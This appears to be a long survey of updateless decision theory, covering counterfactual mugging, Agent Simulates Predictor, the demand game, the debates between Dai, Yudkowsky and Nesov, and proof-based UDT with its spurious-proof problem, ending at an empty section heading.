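An agent that updates on tails gives heads a probability of zero, so it refuses to pay $100 for nothing in return. Omega can predict this refusal, so the agent would have got nothing on heads either. UDT1, on the input "tails", still gives the heads world a weight of one half. It pays because that world contains Omega's prediction of what S returns on "tails", so its choice affects the payoff there.

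Suppose Omega predicts correctly with probability a. Paying is then worth ½ × $10,000a − ½ × $100, and refusing is worth ½ × $10,000(1 − a). Paying is worth more when a is above 0.505, so here too the predictor only needs to be slightly better than chance.

Agents that follow CDT or EDT both refuse to pay, but both would have agreed if asked early enough. According to LessWrong, the deadline differs between them. An EDT agent will commit to paying at any time before it learns how the coin landed, if it thinks its decision correlates with Omega's prediction. A CDT agent will commit only before Omega examines it, because later choices can't affect what Omega found. Both are inconsistent over time, since they want to bind themselves to a choice they will later reject. Either may still pay if it thinks it might be in the simulation Omega runs to make its prediction.

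Nesov ended the post by asking whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit is an example of winning. Making the game symmetrical strengthens the case that it is. Suppose Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then hands over $10,000 if the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that cares only about the side it sees will refuse, since paying doesn't affect the reward, which depends on what it would do on the other side. It always ends up with nothing, while an agent that pays always ends up with $9,900.

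One reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* objected by inventing No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose an agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950(1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. The objection shows how much UDT depends on the prior, though it doesn't refute the theory. The agent should pay because, before it learned anything, it thought beings like Omega were more likely than beings that reward the opposite. Updating would normally correct a foolish prior, but an agent following UDT gives up that correction.

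### Cheating and punishing

In the first two problems, the predictor follows a fixed rule. Dai also applied UDT to a game between two players who both have something to gain. Player A decides whether to cheat player B, and B then decides whether to punish A. Suppose cheating moves $5 from B to A, and punishing costs A $10 and B $1.

| | B's policy: punish cheating | B's policy: let it go |
|---|---|---|
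| A cheats | A −$5, B −$6 | A +$5, B −$5 |
| A is honest | A $0, B $0 | A $0, B $0 |

If B updates on having been cheated, B doesn't punish, because the $5 is already lost and punishing would cost another dollar. If A can predict this, A cheats. B's threat to punish would be as empty as the follower's threat in von Stackelberg's market, so the equilibrium in which B punishes isn't subgame perfect.

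UDT drops the requirement of subgame perfection. B chooses between policies rather than individual acts, and considers what A would have predicted under each. If B's policy is to punish cheating, A foresees a loss of $5 and stays honest, so B loses nothing and never has to punish. B loses $5 if its policy is to let cheating go unpunished. B should therefore adopt the policy of punishing, and if it follows UDT, it would carry out the punishment even if A cheated by mistake.

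This works only if A's decision depends on B's policy. A responsive opponent bases its move on the policy it expects to meet, and an unresponsive opponent makes the same move regardless. Suppose a share c of the people B might meet are unresponsive and will always cheat. A policy of punishing cheaters then costs B $6c on average, and a policy of letting them go costs $5, because everyone cheats. Punishing is the better policy unless more than five people in six are unresponsive. The same reasoning applies to an example on LessWrong, in which Alice threatens to beat up Bob if he steals from her. Carrying out the threat is rational for her if people like Bob seldom steal from someone who would carry it out, because she will rarely have to do so.

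Dai saw a problem with this solution. A could reason about policies too. A might decide to cheat no matter what it predicts about B, expecting B to foresee this and conclude that punishment is pointless. If A is certain to cheat, B loses $5 by not punishing and $6 by punishing, so B doesn't punish and A gains $5.

Both "never cheat, always punish" and "always cheat, never punish" are Nash equilibria of this game. Standard game theory picks the second by reasoning backwards from B's final move. Dai conceded that this method no longer seemed reasonable for UDT agents, and that it was unclear what should replace it. UDT therefore made B consistent over time but left no clear way to choose between the equilibria. Being predictable helps B only if the other player responds to B's policy, rather than the reverse.

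### Where the two ideas came from

Soares and Fallenstein divide UDT into two ideas. The first is that an agent should choose a policy instead of an act. The philosopher David Gauthier argued for this in 1994, and Christopher Meacham proposed a decision procedure similar to Dai's in 2010. The second is that a choice determines an algorithm's output everywhere the algorithm runs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute where Soares and Fallenstein worked, and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn arrived at this idea independently.

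A pair of blackmail problems in Soares and Foallenstein's paper shows why UDT needs both. A researcher who can predict a wealthy AI agent from its source code has written a virus. Once released, the virus will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. An agent that follows CDT would pay once the virus was out, because $100 million is less than $150 million, so the researcher releases it. If the same agent chose a policy by causal reasoning beforehand, it would choose never to pay, and the researcher would not release the virus.

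Suppose the researcher obtained the agent's original code before the agent could choose a policy. If the agent reasons causally, it concludes that nothing it does now can affect a forecast based on that old code, so it sees no benefit in refusing and pays. It needs the second idea to recognise that the old code will deliberate as it does and reach the same conclusion.

Yudkowsky had built a theory around this second idea before Dai wrote about UDT, but had published little of it. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) sums it up as choosing as though one controlled the output of an abstract computation. *Timeless Decision Theory* develops it by adding such computations to the diagrams that causal decision theorists use to show what affects what. An agent that follows the theory takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with a copy of itself, but it still updates on what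 it sees. Replying to Dai's post, Yudkowsky said that counterfactual mugging was outside the class of problems the theory could handle, because the agent no longer assigns heads a probability of one half after it sees the coin.

Combining logical consequences with ordinary updating can also lead an agent to reason as though its choice could change a digit of pi. *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (Drescher 2010) describes two transparent boxes and a predictor that puts a million in the large one only if exactly one of these is true: the agent would take only the large box on seeing the million, or some very distant digit of pi is zero. The agent sees the million, so it knows that exactly one is true and can infer that if it takes both boxes, the digit must be zero. If it wants the digit to be zero, it seems to have a reason to take both.

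UDT1 avoids this inference because it doesn't start from the fact that the million is there. In its world-program, the digit has a one in ten chance of being zero whatever S returns. The large box is full nine times in ten if S one-boxes on seeing the million, and one time in ten if S two-boxes. Counting the $1,000 that the agent can take when the large box is empty, the first policy is worth $900,100 on average and the second $101,000.

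Gary Drescher had arrived at something close to UDT by a different route. In the discussion of *Towards a New Decision Theory*, he said that his book *Good and Real* contains a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent sees that the large box is empty and should still give up the $1,000. He and Nesov both argued for using the original probabilities of the coin toss, not the updated ones. Dai took this idea from Nesov and combined it with the idea of logical consequences.

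### Inputs and computed facts

UDT1.1 calculates the expected utility of each policy without using the input X. But M is itself a computation, and it can use any fact the agent has worked out. Neither UDT1 nor UDT1.1 limits how much the agent can work out before it compares its options.

Suppose Omega replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $100. If it is odd, Omega gives $10,000 to an agent that it predicts would have paid. An agent that hasn't computed the digit gives each case a probability of about one half, so a policy of paying is worth $4,950. If Omega then tells the agent that the digit is even, the agent still pays, because it chose its policy without regard to inputs like this one.

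Suppose instead that the agent is fast enough to compute the digit while evaluating M, and finds that the digit is even. M now assigns probability 1 to histories in which it is even, under every policy. Paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so the agent refuses. The agent acts on a fact it calculated itself, although it disregards the same fact when Omega reports it.

One of the first readers of *Towards a New Decision Theory* recognised that picking the best policy in this way assumes an agent that already knows every logical fact, and gives no guidance about logical uncertainty, such as uncertainty over the trillionth digit of pi. Vladimir Slepnev, who writes as cousin_it, described the problem for an agent with too much computing power. In the comments on *Another attempt to explain UDT* (cousin_it, 2010), he wrote that the formal versions of UDT then in existence "have no concept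 of 'stop thinking'". Thirteen years later, Dai wrote in the same thread that UDT1.1 "is not updateless with regard to logical facts". A logically updateless agent would choose its policy without using certain results of its own computation. Proof-based UDT, a later formal version, doesn't have this property, and proposals called UDT2 have tried to add it.

An opponent's move can be a computed fact, like a digit of pi. In the cheating game, if B simulates A before choosing a policy and finds that A cheats, M assigns probability 1 to histories in which A cheats, whatever policy B adopts. Punishing is worth −$6 and letting it go is worth −$5, so B chooses the policy of letting it go. If B had been unable to run the simulation and had faced a responsive A, it would have chosen the policy of punishing and lost nothing. If A knows in advance that B will run the simulation and treat the result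 as settled, A has an incentive to cheat.

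## 2009 to 2011: weaker players who win, and the comparison with Newcomb's problem

In August 2009, Dai and Yudkowsky argued under Yudkowsky's summary of his timeless decision theory about whether more computing power can leave a rational agent worse off. The argument grew out of a game Dai had invented, in which the players have equal computing power but make decisions differently.

Omega runs a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with three entrants. Two are AIs that follow timeless decision theory, and the reader designs the third. The two AIs read the third entrant's source code. Omega then draws two of the three entrants at random, and they play without knowing whom they face. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 6 and the other gets 0.

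Suppose the reader submits a CDT agent, which will defect. Each of Omega's AIs is equally likely to face the other, which will make the same move, or the CDT agent. Cooperating is therefore worth ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5, and defecting is worth 1. Omega's AIs cooperate, and the CDT agent gets 6 whenever Omega draws it. If the reader instead submits an agent that follows timeless decision theory, all three cooperate and the reader's agent gets only 5.

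Yudkowsky asked what would happen if Omega's AIs resolved to defect whenever someone submitted a CDT agent. The CDT agent would then get 1, and the reader would have a reason not to submit one. But this works only if the reader responds to the AIs' resolution, rather than the AIs responding to the reader. Yudkowsky said that who acts first in such a negotiation was an open problem.

### Who moves logically first

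Dai proposed that the logical order of moves depends on who can simulate whom. If A can simulate B but B can't simulate A, then B can treat A's move as depending on B's, while A has to take B's move as given. So B moves logically first, even if both act at the same moment or A acts earlier.

Yudkowsky replied that moving second seemed to be a disadvantage in every case he knew of, and asked for counterexamples. In Chicken, moving second lets the opponent win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. But a player with more computing power can always use less of it, and a player with more knowledge can follow the strategy they would have used without it. A rational agent should therefore never regret having either. Yudkowsky thought that a theory whose agents do regret this is inconsistent. He also doubted that any fixed logical order exists, since both players would want to go first.

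Dai answered that using less computing power isn't always possible. If the opponent reasons the same way, it may also decide to use less, and neither gains an advantage. An opponent that can't simulate the stronger player also can't check whether that player has held back, so it may not believe that it has. A player has neither problem if it lacks the computing power and its opponent knows this. Dai called this the phenomenon of "stupid winners", and wondered whether he was in the position of a two-boxer who asks why the supposedly stupid one-boxers keep winning.

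Yudkowsky wasn't convinced that his theory had this consequence. He argued that an agent shouldn't respond to most threats, because responding gives others a reason to make them. It should respond to offers it wants others to make, such as a trade that benefits both sides. A player who reasons "if I do X, they'll do Y" has no guarantee of Y, since the other player could have chosen to respond differently. But Yudkowsky had no procedure for telling a threat from an offer, and he agreed that his theory's treatment of logical order was incomplete.

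Other participants soon found counterexamples to the claim that moving second always hurts. In war, a commander who knows the enemy's plan and hides their own has an advantage. When a buyer and a seller are both unsure what something is worth, each may prefer the other to name a price first. Dai added rock-paper-scissors, where the player who can foresee the other's move always wins.

Someone suggested that a player could get round this with a conditional strategy, such as "rock if you play scissors". Dai replied that he could then base his move on a calculation that only he had enough computing power to finish. The conditional strategy works only for a player who can predict the other's move, so it doesn't remove the advantage of greater computing power.

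They also discussed rock-paper-scissors between two programs with equal computing power, each of which can read the other's source code. Suppose each program has 100 million computation steps and no source of random numbers. It can use nearly all of its steps to apply a scrambling function repeatedly, then convert the result into a move. The opponent can predict the move only by repeating the whole calculation, which leaves it no steps to act on the answer. Each player in this game benefits from being hard to predict, whereas in Chicken a driver who will not swerve benefits when the other driver foresees it.

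### Unintentional simulation

In the same discussion, Dai described a Prisoner's Dilemma in which UDT does badly because one agent can compute more. He gave a shorter version in a January 2011 message, which he later reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. Two agents follow UDT1 or UDT1.1. Agent A must decide within 10^100 computation steps, while agent B has 3^^^3, a tower of exponents more than seven trillion 3s high. Both agents know these limits.

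With the payoffs used earlier, the agents reason as follows:

1. B starts to work out what would follow from cooperating and from defecting. The mathematical intuition M does this work, and one fact that bears on it is A's move.
2. B has far more steps than A, so it can run A's whole computation. It now knows A's move for certain, and M assigns that move probability 1 whatever B does.
3. If A cooperates, B gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If A defects, B gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. B defects in both cases.
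4. A can't simulate B, but it can follow the argument in the first three steps. It concludes that B will defect, so it defects too.

Each gets 1. If they had been unable to simulate each other, and each had expected the other to reason the same way, both would have cooperated and got 2.

Dai called this the "unintentional simulation" problem, because B never chooses to simulate A. Nesov had asked why B would provoke mutual defection, and Dai answered that in his formulation B has no choice. UDT1 chooses among outputs and UDT1.1 among policies, but neither chooses how M does its work. Yudkowsky's principle that an agent can always use less computing power doesn't help B, because using less isn't among the options UDT compares.

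Nesov also suggested that A's move might depend on B's, in which case simulating A would yield a rule instead of a single move. Someone replied that B can keep running the simulation until A runs out of steps and has to give an answer.

The weaker player, A, doesn't win this game, since it also gets 1 instead of 2. Moving logically first doesn't help A, because B defects whatever A does. Foresight harms UDT agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma because they could otherwise have cooperated, but it does no harm when both players would have defected anyway.

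### The stupid winner paradox

The weaker player does gain in the demand game. Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, listed this among the open problems in a November 2010 post and called it "the stupid winner paradox". He thought two superintelligences could presumably agree to take $5 each, whereas a human playing against one can demand $9 and get it.

Dai explains in a later comment in the same thread why the human can count on this. The human knows that the opponent isn't logically updateless and will therefore treat whatever number it computes as settled.

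UDT1.1 was supposed to prevent this kind of loss by comparing whole policies. Suppose an agent using it compares always writing 5 with writing the best response to whatever it foresees. If the agent doesn't yet know the human's number, and believes that the human will write 5 against an opponent who insists on 5, then insisting is worth $5 and yielding is worth $1. If the agent has already simulated the human and found a 9, it assigns probability 1 to the 9 under both policies, so insisting is worth nothing and yielding is still worth $1.

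An agent that considered policies before simulating might demand more than 5. If the human would give way to any firm demand, a policy of always writing 9 would earn the agent $9. But the human could adopt the same policy, and then both would get nothing. So UDT1.1 clearly does badly by yielding, but it is less clear what it should do instead.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

In April 2010, Drescher turned the difficulty into a version of Newcomb's problem, now called Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP). Slepnev published it the following year in *Example decision theory problem*, where Drescher credited Dai and others with the Prisoner's Dilemmas he had derived it from.

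The boxes and payoffs are the same as in the standard Newcomb's problem. The predictor doesn't have the computing power to simulate the agent, but it knows that the agent follows UDT and how much the agent can compute. The agent can simulate the predictor in full.

The agent simulates the predictor and learns the forecast. Once the forecast is fixed, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the forecast is. The predictor can work this out without running the agent, so it forecasts two-boxing and leaves one box empty. The agent's simulation correctly shows this forecast, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

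The story in *Example decision theory problem* is consistent. The predictor correctly forecasts what the agent will do, and the agent correctly simulates that forecast. Some readers suspected a contradiction because the predictor has to foresee the agent's choice, while the agent treats the forecast as if it didn't depend on that choice. The table shows what would happen with agents that respond to the simulated forecast in other ways.

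| Agent's response to the forecast it has computed | Which forecast is correct | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box either way | One-boxing | $1,000,000 |
| Takes both boxes either way | Two-boxing | $1,000 |
| Does what the predictor forecast | Both | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Does the opposite | Neither | $1,001,000 or $0 |

An agent that follows original UDT belongs in the second row, although it would prefer the first. The last row shows that an agent able to simulate the predictor could also make it fail. So if a story has a predictor that stays reliable against an agent with far more computing power, it assumes that the agent doesn't try to be unpredictable. UDT agents satisfy this assumption because they take both boxes whichever forecast they find.

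A commenter called ata asked Slepnev (cousin_it) why the agent couldn't simply decide not to simulate the predictor. The predictor would foresee this decision and could fill the box. Slepnev agreed that this would solve the problem, but said the challenge was to find a general theory that gives this answer without anyone adding it by hand.

Ata then asked why UDT wouldn't still take one box after simulating the predictor. It could take the empty box so that the box would be full in other possible worlds, which is the same reasoning that leads it to pay in counterfactual mugging. Slepnev answered that the existing formal versions of UDT wouldn't find a proof that taking one box leads the predictor to forecast it. Later formal work on ASP examined when such proofs exist.

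### A box it sees and a box it computes

Ata's second question is about a strange feature of UDT. When the boxes are transparent, a UDT agent that sees the million takes only one box, but in ASP it computes what is in the box and takes both. The table compares the cases, assuming that the predictor is always right.

| Problem | Who predicts whom | What the agent knows about the large box | UDT1.1 does | UDT1.1 gets |
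|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Newcomb | The predictor foresees the agent's choice | Nothing before choosing | Takes one box | $1,000,000 |
| Transparent Newcomb | The predictor foresees the agent's choice on seeing a full box | Sees the contents | Takes one box | $1,000,000 |
| ASP | The predictor reasons about the agent; the agent simulates the predictor | Computes the contents | Takes both boxes | $1,000 |

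The agent knows as much about the box in ASP as in the transparent problem, but it uses that knowledge at a different point in its calculation. In the transparent problem, "the large box is full" is an input. UDT1.1 compares policies before it uses its input, so it has already chosen the policy of taking one box when it takes into account that the box is full.

Dai explained in *Towards a New Decision Theory* that a UDT agent receiving an input can safely ignore a world-program if the program never calls the agent with that input and doesn't depend on the agent's output. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the world with an empty box meets only the first condition. The agent never sees a million in that world, but whether the box is empty depends on what the agent would do if it saw a million, so the agent can't ignore that world.

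In ASP, the agent gets the same fact from its own calculation. By the time it compares policies, M has already computed the forecast, so the world in which the predictor made the opposite forecast has probability zero under every policy. Dai's two conditions don't apply, because they govern inputs and this fact isn't an input. The digit of pi in counterfactual mugging raised the same difficulty.

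Making the boxes transparent doesn't help an agent that can also compute their contents. If the agent simulates the predictor before comparing policies, M treats the forecast as fixed, as before. The predictor expects this and leaves the large box empty, so the agent takes only the $1,000.

### Is the demand game a Newcomb problem?

Each player in the demand game predicts the other, so the game resembles Newcomb's problem from either side. From the human's side, the human is the chooser and the UDT agent is the predictor. The human picks 9 because the agent will foresee it and write 1, much as a one-boxer takes one box because the predictor will have foreseen it and put a million dollars inside. But Newcomb's predictor follows a fixed rule and has no stake in the payout. The UDT agent is also playing for money, and the human's gain depends on the agent choosing to write 1.

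From the agent's side, the game is closer to ASP. The human is the predictor, and the agent is the chooser who can simulate the predictor. The human's number acts like the large box, since a demand of 9 leaves the agent $1 and a demand of 5 leaves it $5.

| | Human expects it to insist on 5, so writes 5 | Human expects it to yield, so writes 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent insists on 5 | $5 | $0 |
| Agent writes the best response | $5 | $1 |

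These are the agent's payoffs. As in ASP, one action (here, yielding) is at least as good as the other in each column, yet the agent does better when its opponent expects it to insist. Taking both boxes in ASP gains $1,000 in either column, while yielding in the demand game gains $1 if the human writes 9 and nothing if the human writes 5. The agent therefore loses money by insisting only if the human has misjudged it or has decided to write 9 regardless.

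ASP also leaves out the conflict between the players. Its predictor wants only to be right and gains nothing by leaving the box empty. In the demand game, the human gains when the agent gives in, and so would rather not learn that the agent insists on 5 if not knowing this would make it give in. A solution to ASP might therefore not solve the demand game.

### When it matters how an agent reaches its decision

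On 12 April 2010, Dai used Drescher's method of turning games into Newcomb problems to produce two more, which appear in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. He was replying to Nesov, who wanted to describe the agent's surroundings, including any predictor, as depending only on the agent's strategy and not on its source code. Dai thought this was impossible in general.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, Omega runs an exact simulation of the agent for 10^100 steps and predicts one-boxing only if the simulation gives that answer in that time. The agent itself has 10^200 free steps to decide. An agent that takes one box after 10^150 steps will find it empty, because Omega's simulation ran out of time, while an agent that gives the same answer after a few steps will get a million. The two agents have the same policy in UDT1.1's sense, since both give the same output for the same input.

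An agent that uses its extra steps to work out what Omega's simulation did will find that the simulation gave no answer. One box is therefore empty, so the agent will take both and leave with $1,000. It ends up $999,000 worse off for using the free computing power, although it could have stopped early.

In the other problem, Omega shows the agent a million boxes and lets it take one. Omega has spent 10^100 steps trying to predict the choice, using any shortcuts it could find, and has put $1 million in every box except the one it predicts. The agent has 10^100 + 10^50 steps but doesn't have the source code of Omega's predictor.

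No box is inherently better than another. An agent that breaks the tie with a simple rule, such as taking the first box, is easy to predict and gets nothing. It should instead choose by a calculation that takes more than 10^100 steps and has no shortcuts, much like the programs playing rock-paper-scissors. If Omega then has to guess at random among the million boxes, the agent gets $1 million with probability 0.999999, so its expected payoff is $999,999.

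The agent needs to be predictable in the first problem and unpredictable in the second. Dai concluded that the computation behind a decision can affect the world through many properties besides its final output. He wasn't sure that UDT1 fails in these problems for the same reason as in ASP. It seemed to spend too long thinking in both ASP and the time-limited problem, but he acknowledged that this similarity might be superficial.

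### Is the weaker player a rock?

Nesov didn't think ASP or the demand game revealed a fault in UDT. Replying to cousin_it's list, he said the predictor in ASP is in effect a rock, because it doesn't depend on the agent's decision. The problem stipulates a two-boxing rock rather than a one-boxing rock, so the agent loses. The human in the demand game is likewise a "$9 rock", he said, and there is "nothing to be surprised about".

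If someone carves a 9 on a rock and submits it as a player, the best reply is 1. An agent that writes 5 to punish the demand for 9 gets nothing. Nesov added that giving each kind of agent a different problem, and observing that some kinds get a better one, proves nothing. An agent has to decide within the problem it faces, and can't choose to be a different agent facing a different problem.

Drescher accepted that the predictor doesn't depend on the agent's choice in UDT's sense of "depend". But he questioned whether this was the right sense for making decisions, and said that UDT's own answer couldn't settle that. Slepnev agreed, and found it significant that a human like himself could win in this situation while UDT couldn't.

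Thirteen years later, in the same thread, Dai replied to Nesov that neither opponent is a rock, because both decide by reasoning about the agent. The predictor leaves the box empty because it knows that UDT1.1 will inevitably simulate it, update on the forecast and then prefer to take both boxes. The human demands 9 for a similar reason.

One way to test the two descriptions is to replace the UDT agent with one that always writes 5, and tell the human. A rock with a 9 on it would still show 9, and the new agent would get nothing. A human who reasons as Dai describes would see that writing 9 now leaves both with nothing, and would write 5. The human's number depends on the agent's policy, so Dai's description fits the story better.

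But that test assumes the human would learn about the change. In the version by Soares and Fallenstein, the human has only heard that the agent predicts very well. If that is all they know, they may demand 9 from any good predictor, whether or not it would give way. Such a predictor would gain nothing by refusing, and Nesov's rock would be a fair description of the human. So who is right depends partly on what the human has learned about the agent and how they learned it.

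Suppose that with probability s the human correctly detects whether the agent will insist on 5, and writes 5 if it will and 9 if it won't. Otherwise the human writes 9 regardless. Insisting is worth $5s and yielding is worth $1, so insisting is better if s is above 0.2. If ASP's predictor detects the agent's policy with probability s and otherwise leaves the box empty, taking one box is worth $1,000,000s and taking both is worth $1,000, so taking one box is better if s is above 0.001. If s is between 0.001 and 0.2 in both problems, the agent should treat the human as a rock and yield, but should still take only one box.

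Yudkowsky had addressed a similar argument in 2009, when he compared an opponent that always defects to a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it. He thought that if nobody wrote the D, the cardboard really does move logically first, because it can't respond to anything. But someone who writes a D because they expect the other player to give way has already responded to that player. He asked who wrote the letter and why they chose it. In the demand game, the human writes the 9 because of what they expect from the agent.

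Nesov's argument is also awkwardly similar to the argument for taking both boxes in the standard problem. A causal decision theorist treats the forecast as fixed because the predictor has already made it, and defenders of UDT reject this. Yet in ASP, the UDT agent treats the forecast as fixed because it has already computed it. A defender of UDT therefore has to explain why computing the forecast removes its dependence on the agent's choice when the passage of time doesn't. In a 2023 reply to Dai, Nesov preferred a modified version of ASP in which the agent may simulate the predictor but doesn't have to, and needn't use the result in any particular way.

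### Does the problem reward irrationality?

Causal decision theorists say that one-boxers get rich because Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. A defender of UDT might want to say the same about ASP and the demand game, where agents that ignore what they have computed do better.

Yudkowsky tried to distinguish problems that test a decision theory from problems that merely penalize agents for using it. In his 2009 summary, he limited the claims of timeless decision theory to problems in which the payoff depends on the type of decision the agent makes, but not on anything else about the algorithm that produced it. The standard Newcomb problem qualifies because the predictor fills the box for anyone who will take only that box, whatever their reasons. A problem in which the predictor paid people for following CDT, whatever they chose, would not qualify.

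The three-player game was meant as a counterexample to those claims. Yudkowsky said he would defend them by arguing that his AIs respond to how the newcomer's decision depends on their own, not directly to the decision itself, which puts the game outside the class of problems he had in mind. The demand game falls outside that class for the same reason. The human responds to the fact that the agent's number will depend on the human's own, not to the number the agent finally writes.

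ASP is harder to exclude because its predictor considers only whether the agent will take one box, as in the standard problem, and an agent that foreseeably takes one box gets the million. Chris Leong asks whether ASP is a "fair" problem in the title of a 2018 post listed on LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page. By Yudkowsky's criterion, the answer depends on how much the predictor can find out. If the predictor can recognise an agent that simulates it and takes one box anyway, it rewards a decision, and the problem is as fair as Newcomb's. If the predictor leaves the box empty for every agent with enough computing power to simulate it, it punishes computing power, and no decision theory could prevent that.

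One reader of *Example decision theory problem* would have excluded ASP. On this view, a decision theory takes a description of the world and returns a strategy, meaning an action for each possible observation. A predictor is part of the world, so it may examine the strategy but not the decision theory that produced it. This would make ASP ill-posed, since its predictor reasons about UDT itself. The rule would also exclude Dai's two variants, in which the predictor responds to how long the agent takes or how it breaks a tie. But actual programs take time to run, and anyone with the source code can examine more than the strategy, so the rule makes the theory easier to state by leaving out situations that actual programs could face.

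Schwarz doubts that any criterion of fairness could settle these arguments. His *On Functional Decision Theory* reviews a later theory by Yudkowsky and Soares, closely related to UDT, that tells an agent to consider what would follow if the theory itself recommended each option. Yudkowsky and Soares held that it does at least as well as CDT and EDT in every fair problem, meaning one where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, or would behave, in that problem. Schwarz replied that the claim rests on how we interpret the word "depends". An evidential decision theorist will count correlations as a kind of dependence. A causal decision theorist will say the standard Newcomb problem is itself unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz knew of no independent criterion by which the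 new theory always wins.

Schwarz also pointed out two ways to measure how well an agent does. One can compare agents in the same situation, or one can take into account that different agents end up in different situations. By the first measure, someone already facing a blackmailer does better by paying $1 to escape ruin, and Schwarz thinks they would be insane not to. People who are known to refuse do better by the second measure, because fewer people try to blackmail them.

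In the demand game, an agent facing a demand for 9 is better off with $1 than with nothing, so by the first measure it should write 1. By the second measure, it should be the kind of agent that people don't ask for 9. A causal decision theorist can accept this as another case in which rational people get less money, but UDT's defenders can't, because they used the second measure to argue for taking one box even when the million is visible. They therefore need to explain why their agent yields to the human.

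Schwarz suggested that someone who wants an agent to resist blackmail could change what it cares about and leave its decision theory alone. Suppose an agent that follows CDT is so proud that accepting $1 out of $10 feels like an insult, which is as bad for it as losing $2. Against a demand of 9, writing 1 is now worth $1 − $2 = −$1 and refusing is worth $0, so it refuses. A human who knows this has no reason to demand 9. The agent still plays a best response to the number it foresees, and more computing power doesn't make it yield.

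## 2011 to 2015: formal models, and how the loss depends on accuracy

Whether a UDT agent has to take both boxes in ASP depends on what it can conclude about its own choices. Dai left those conclusions to an unspecified "mathematical intuition", M, so the early arguments about ASP and the demand game relied on informal descriptions of what M would do. Slepnev replaced M with a search for formal proofs. A proof search can't assign probabilities, as M was meant to, but it let researchers prove what an agent would choose.

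### Choosing a policy by proof

This approach became proof-based UDT. In the version that Soares and Fallenstein give, the algorithm starts with descriptions of two programs. One is the agent, A, which returns a policy. The other is the environment, E, which contains the agent and returns an outcome. The algorithm also has a list of policies and a list of possible outcomes, sorted from best to worst. It works as follows:

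1. Take the best outcome on the list.
2. For each policy in turn, check whether there is a proof that if A returns this policy, E returns this outcome. If there is, return the policy and stop.
3. If no policy passes, move on to the next-best outcome and repeat step 2.
4. If the outcomes run out, return the first policy on the list.

The proofs are in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can code programs and their runs as numbers, so some theorems of PA are about what programs do. But a search that hasn't yet found a proof might still find one later, so the algorithm needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. Nobody can build one, but Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best policy, not compute it.

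We can run the algorithm on the blackmail problem in which a researcher has the agent's original code and will release a virus only if confident that the agent will pay. In millions of dollars, the outcomes are 0 if the researcher holds the virus back, −100 if the agent pays, and −150 if the agent refuses and the virus activates. The algorithm starts with the best outcome, 0, and looks for a proof that paying leads to it. There is none, because the researcher would blackmail an agent that pays. The algorithm then looks for a proof that refusing leads to 0. The researcher's copy of the agent runs the same program, so if the agent refuses, the copy refuses too, and the researcher doesn't release the virus. PA proves this, so the algorithm returns "refuse" before it reaches −100 or −150.

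Any proof that refusing leads to 0 has to establish that the researcher was studying a copy of the agent, so nobody had to supply that fact to the algorithm separately.

### Spurious proofs

In formal logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. So if PA proves that an agent won't take some action, it also proves that taking the action leads to a million dollars, and that it leads to no money. Such proofs are spurious because they rely only on the fact that the agent won't take the action, not on what the action would bring.

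The standard example is a choice between $5 and $10. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, describes an agent that looks for a proof of what each action yields, keeps the first proof it finds for each, and takes the action with the higher proven payoff. Suppose that if there were a proof that taking the $10 yields nothing, the agent would find it before the proof that taking the $10 yields $10. The agent then takes the $5, for the following reason:

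1. Assume that PA proves the agent takes the $5.
2. PA then also proves that the agent doesn't take the $10, and therefore that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing.
3. The agent finds this spurious proof, compares $5 with nothing, and takes the $5.
4. So PA proves that if there is a proof that the agent takes the $5, the agent takes the $5. By Löb's theorem, whenever PA proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P. PA therefore proves that the agent takes the $5, and the agent does so.

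Nesov's fix is a rule that the agent applies before anything else. If PA proves that the agent won't take some action, the agent immediately takes it. That would make the theorem false, so if PA is sound (proves only true statements), no such theorem exists and the agent never finds a spurious proof. Slepnev called this "playing chicken with the universe" and used it in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* to prove that an agent takes one box in the standard Newcomb problem. The world-program in that problem calls the agent directly, so the agent can prove from the program's code alone that one box yields $1,000,000 and both yield $1,000. The rule ensures that it finds no conflicting proofs.

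Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm doesn't need a separate rule when it evaluates its own policies, because it tests the best outcome first. If it acted on a spurious proof, it would choose the policy that PA proved it wouldn't choose, which can't happen if PA is sound.

For a simple class of agents that know the order in which they search for proofs, Benson-Tilsen proved that no other search strategy guarantees the best result in every universe. The fix is still awkward because the agent deliberately undermines its self-knowledge. It also doesn't extend easily to agents that reason with probabilities, because an agent that immediately takes any action it assigns probability zero may only raise that probability to an infinitesimal.

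*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains why two simpler remedies fail. Looking for short proofs first doesn't help, because spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the universe becomes harder to predict. Adding uncertainty doesn't help either, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces the choice between $5 and $10 can make the same mistake within that 95%.

### Slepnev's model of ASP

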